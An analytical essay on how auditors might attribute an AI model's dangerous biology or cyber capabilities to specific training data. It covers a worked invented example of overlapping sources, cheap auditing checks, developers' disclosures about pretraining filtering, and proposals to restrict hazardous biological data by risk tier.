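Developers sometimes say in passing where a capability came from. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained its model Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". The first statement is about which data were present, and the second suggests that general training was sufficient. But general web training data include many pages about computer security, and Anthropic's statements do not show whether those pages were necessary.

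### When two sources overlap

Here is an invented example. A corpus has 50 documents that state a fact and 2,000 documents of secondary coverage. Each secondary document is worth 2% of a direct one, so together they are worth 40 direct documents, and the total is 90. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase, roughly the slope that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM. Then

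points lost = 10 × log₁₀(total before removal / total after removal).

Removing the direct documents lowers the score by 10 × log₁₀(90/40), or about 3.5 points. Removing the secondary ones instead lowers it by 10 × log₁₀(90/50), or about 2.6 points. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that neither source matters much and that removing both would lower the score by about 6 points.

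Removing both sources reduces the model's score to its floor, which is what it would get by guessing. The formula breaks down at zero documents, so suppose the model reaches this floor when the total falls to one direct document. The loss is then 10 × log₁₀(90), or about 19.5 points. Testing one source at a time understates how much each one contributes, because the other can mostly stand in for it.

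Whether a source counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the threshold. The direct documents alone keep the model about 17 points above its floor, and the secondary documents alone keep it about 16 points above. If the threshold is 15 points above the floor, either source is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If it is 18 points above, neither source is sufficient alone, so both are necessary.

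One way to divide the credit is to average each source's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, gives the direct documents about 10 of the 19.5 points and the secondary ones about 9. This split is reasonable for assigning credit, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a developer deletes one source and keeps the other.

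The result is also very sensitive to the value of a secondary document:

| Value of each secondary document | Loss from removing direct documents | Loss from removing secondary documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 2% | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 7.0 points |

Researchers haven't measured this value for reviews or news reports, so an auditor can't work out the loss from document counts alone.

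The safest approach is to test every combination of data sources, which requires four models for two sources and 16 for four. GRAM, a method described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, could greatly reduce the training required. Like Shilov and colleagues' method for biology, it confines each labelled subject to neurons that the developer can delete. Researchers at AE Studio used it for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language, which gave them 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

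The researchers labelled text by subject, but an auditor could try labelling direct documents and secondary coverage separately. Deleting a group of neurons only approximates retraining without the text, so it would be important to check a few of the versions against models actually trained without it.

### Checks an auditor could make

An auditor will rarely be able to retrain a large model, but cheaper checks can rule out some explanations.

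One way to investigate which data a dangerous capability came from is to compare the model's answers about rare and popular items within the subject. If the model answers questions about much-studied viruses but not about obscure ones, it may have learned from general coverage or from the many papers on the popular viruses. If it reliably gives an unguessable result that only one obscure paper reports, it probably trained on that paper or a copy of it. To find such cases, an auditor needs to count how often items appear in the training corpus, since page views are too rough an estimate.

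Another method is to test a model's knowledge of a paper's wording and content separately, as researchers have done with books. A model that continues a long, distinctive passage word for word has almost certainly trained on that paper or a near-copy, while one that knows only the findings could have learned them elsewhere. Failure to continue the passage is weaker evidence that the model didn't train on the paper, especially for a chat model.

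Rare items may also be harder, so the auditor should match questions on difficulty. Human ratings are a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model. A model trained without the subject, such as one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, might be a better guide. If such a model answers a question correctly, the question probably requires only general knowledge, a clue in the wording or a lucky guess.

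An auditor needs access to the corpus to search for near-copies. The search should cover paraphrases and translations as well as passages with a few words changed, and it can't rely only on a list of names. As an alternative, researchers at Anthropic have tried training a "canary" model on harmful text and flagging any document that it predicts much better than an ordinary model does. An auditor could use this method to find relevant pages that never mention the virus by name.

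A control subject helps to show whether the model is unusually good at the dangerous subject or just good at science. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology to see whether their filter had damaged closely related knowledge, and 53 subjects outside biology to see whether it had made the model worse in general. If a model does just as well on a neighbouring subject for which the corpus has no comparable papers, there is less reason to think that the papers on the dangerous subject gave it the capability.

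| Check | Without the corpus | With the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and popular items | Rough, and poor for rare items | Counts of relevant documents |
| Wording and gist | Possible | Also shows which documents contain the wording |
| Matching on difficulty | Possible | Possible |
| Near-copies | Not possible | Possible |
| Control subject | Compares scores only | Also shows how well the corpus covers each subject |

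These checks can make an attribution more or less plausible, but they can't show that the papers were necessary. That still takes retraining.

Complete openness may also be undesirable for hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Auditors of a commercial model would probably need confidential access to the hazardous documents in its corpus, which are the ones they most need to see.

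### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published the clearest measurement. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on a corpus without the documents that a classifier had flagged. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both corpora had the same number of examples.

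On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the collection that also supplied O'Brien and colleagues' test, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant drop on harmless chemistry and biology questions, or on prose, code and the other controls.

This supports a claim of the fourth kind, with an amount of 2.9 points. But two thirds of the advantage survived the filtering. The classifier may have missed relevant documents, the model may have learned from secondary coverage, or the questions may contain clues to their answers. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so we can learn little from the experiment about how filtering would affect a much stronger model. The reported result is for one of several filter settings. If the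 researchers chose that setting because of its scores on the same tests, the figures probably make the filter look somewhat better than it is.

Their comparison of filters shows that a classifier's accuracy alone is not enough to establish that a filter works. They first tested classifiers on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself with written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers used both in sequence to filter a corpus, the model trained on it did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

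OpenAI has disclosed some filtering but no measured effect. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the two open-weight models' pretraining data was filtered for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that several biology-related datasets were cut by about half. In the invented example above, halving all the relevant text would cause a drop of only 3 points. OpenAI halved only some datasets, so this step alone probably made little difference to facts that appear often elsewhere.

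I found less detail about filtering in the 2026 documents. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* mentions rigorous filtering to reduce potential risks. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering pipeline and gives the removal of personal information as an example. The card also attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of the pretraining data, but the summary where this claim appears doesn't describe the changes.

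European rules require a separate account of the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It lists "safety filtering" as a processing step but doesn't specify which subjects were filtered, how, or how much text was removed. In the section for the most relevant web domains, OpenAI lists only categories, such as research repositories and government resources. An outsider couldn't use the summary to check whether the training data included a particular paper.

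According to the same summary, OpenAI trained Astra partly on text written by its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which complicates attribution. If an earlier model learned a fact from a web page, it could restate that fact in text used to train Astra, even if a filter removed the page itself. OpenAI may well filter this text too, but an auditor would need to search it as well as the web pages.

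Anthropic's recent disclosures are also brief. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification as ways of filtering data. O'Brien and colleagues list the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 among several developers' documents that mention filtering for harmful content, but found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the table of safeguards against misuse of Claude Opus 4 lists measures such as classifiers that screen conversations, monitoring, and rewards for finding weaknesses, but not data filtering.

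Outside tests can't show which data a dangerous capability came from. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model beat every earlier model the group had tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. This result doesn't show that OpenAI's data filtering failed. The filtering may have targeted narrower knowledge than the benchmarks cover, and nobody outside the company can compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data.

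Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risk. These are understandable reasons not to publish a corpus, but weaker reasons not to publish the share of documents removed or the difference between a small filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues published that difference while revealing little about how Anthropic trains its commercial models.

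### Restricting biological data by level of risk

Filtering removes already public text from one developer's corpus. Another proposal is to restrict biological data at the source, according to how hazardous it is. Most data would stay open, users would have to register or pass a check to access more sensitive data, and only approved researchers could use the most hazardous data, in secure settings.

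Restricting a result has some advantages over leaving the problem to developers. The result stays out of every corpus, including those of developers who don't filter. It also stays off the open web, so a filtered model can't look it up, and it is harder to put the knowledge back into an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and datasets, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. They suspect that assembling genuinely hazardous training data could be substantially harder.

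Restricting data by its level of risk needn't deprive legitimate scientists of AI tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give its model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. A developer could also train a general model on filtered text, then continue training a copy on the restricted data for registered biologists. With GRAM, one model could serve both registered biologists and other users. However, Anthropic has tested GRAM only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, measuring only how well they predict text, and has not used it in any Claude model.

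Restricting data is difficult in practice because nobody can recall data that people have already copied, and somebody has to decide which data are hazardous before anyone knows how they might be useful. More fundamentally, a capable model may not need the restricted data, because it can piece together a dangerous ability from scattered material that is harmless on its own.

For specific facts, the evidence is mostly against this objection. Small models rarely combined separate facts without written reasoning, and documents that don't state a fact seem to teach it poorly. In the invented example, 2,000 secondary documents kept the model well above its floor, but few hazardous results attract so much discussion. Twenty secondary documents at the same rate would count for less than half of one direct document. If an experimental result is hard to predict and only a few papers report it, restricting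 those papers should make a model much less likely to learn it.

There are exceptions. A widely discussed result may still appear explicitly in reviews and news reports, and a model that writes out its reasoning may still reach a restricted conclusion if both premises remain unrestricted.

The objection is much stronger for skills, because models learn procedures from many documents that never mention the task. The best agents, for example, wrote Brainfuck programs by relying on Python. No plausible rule would restrict everything that teaches a model to plan an experiment, analyse data or find a fault in a procedure. Anthropic acknowledges that filtering and GRAM have a similar limit, because some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

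Building a biological weapon takes both facts and skills. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that most of the risk comes from help with long processes that require repeated interactions, rather than from single pieces of information. It added that these processes are prone to failure and often have at least one bottleneck. If a bottleneck depends on an unpredictable fact, restricting that fact could make the whole process harder, even for someone with a very capable model. Restricting data will probably achieve little if the bottleneck depends on troubleshooting or laboratory technique.

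Multiple-choice questions can't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same long, harmless laboratory problem, let both use search tools and write out their reasoning, and record the step at which each fails. If the filtered model fails only where it needs a removed fact, researchers could give it that fact and see whether it then completes the task.
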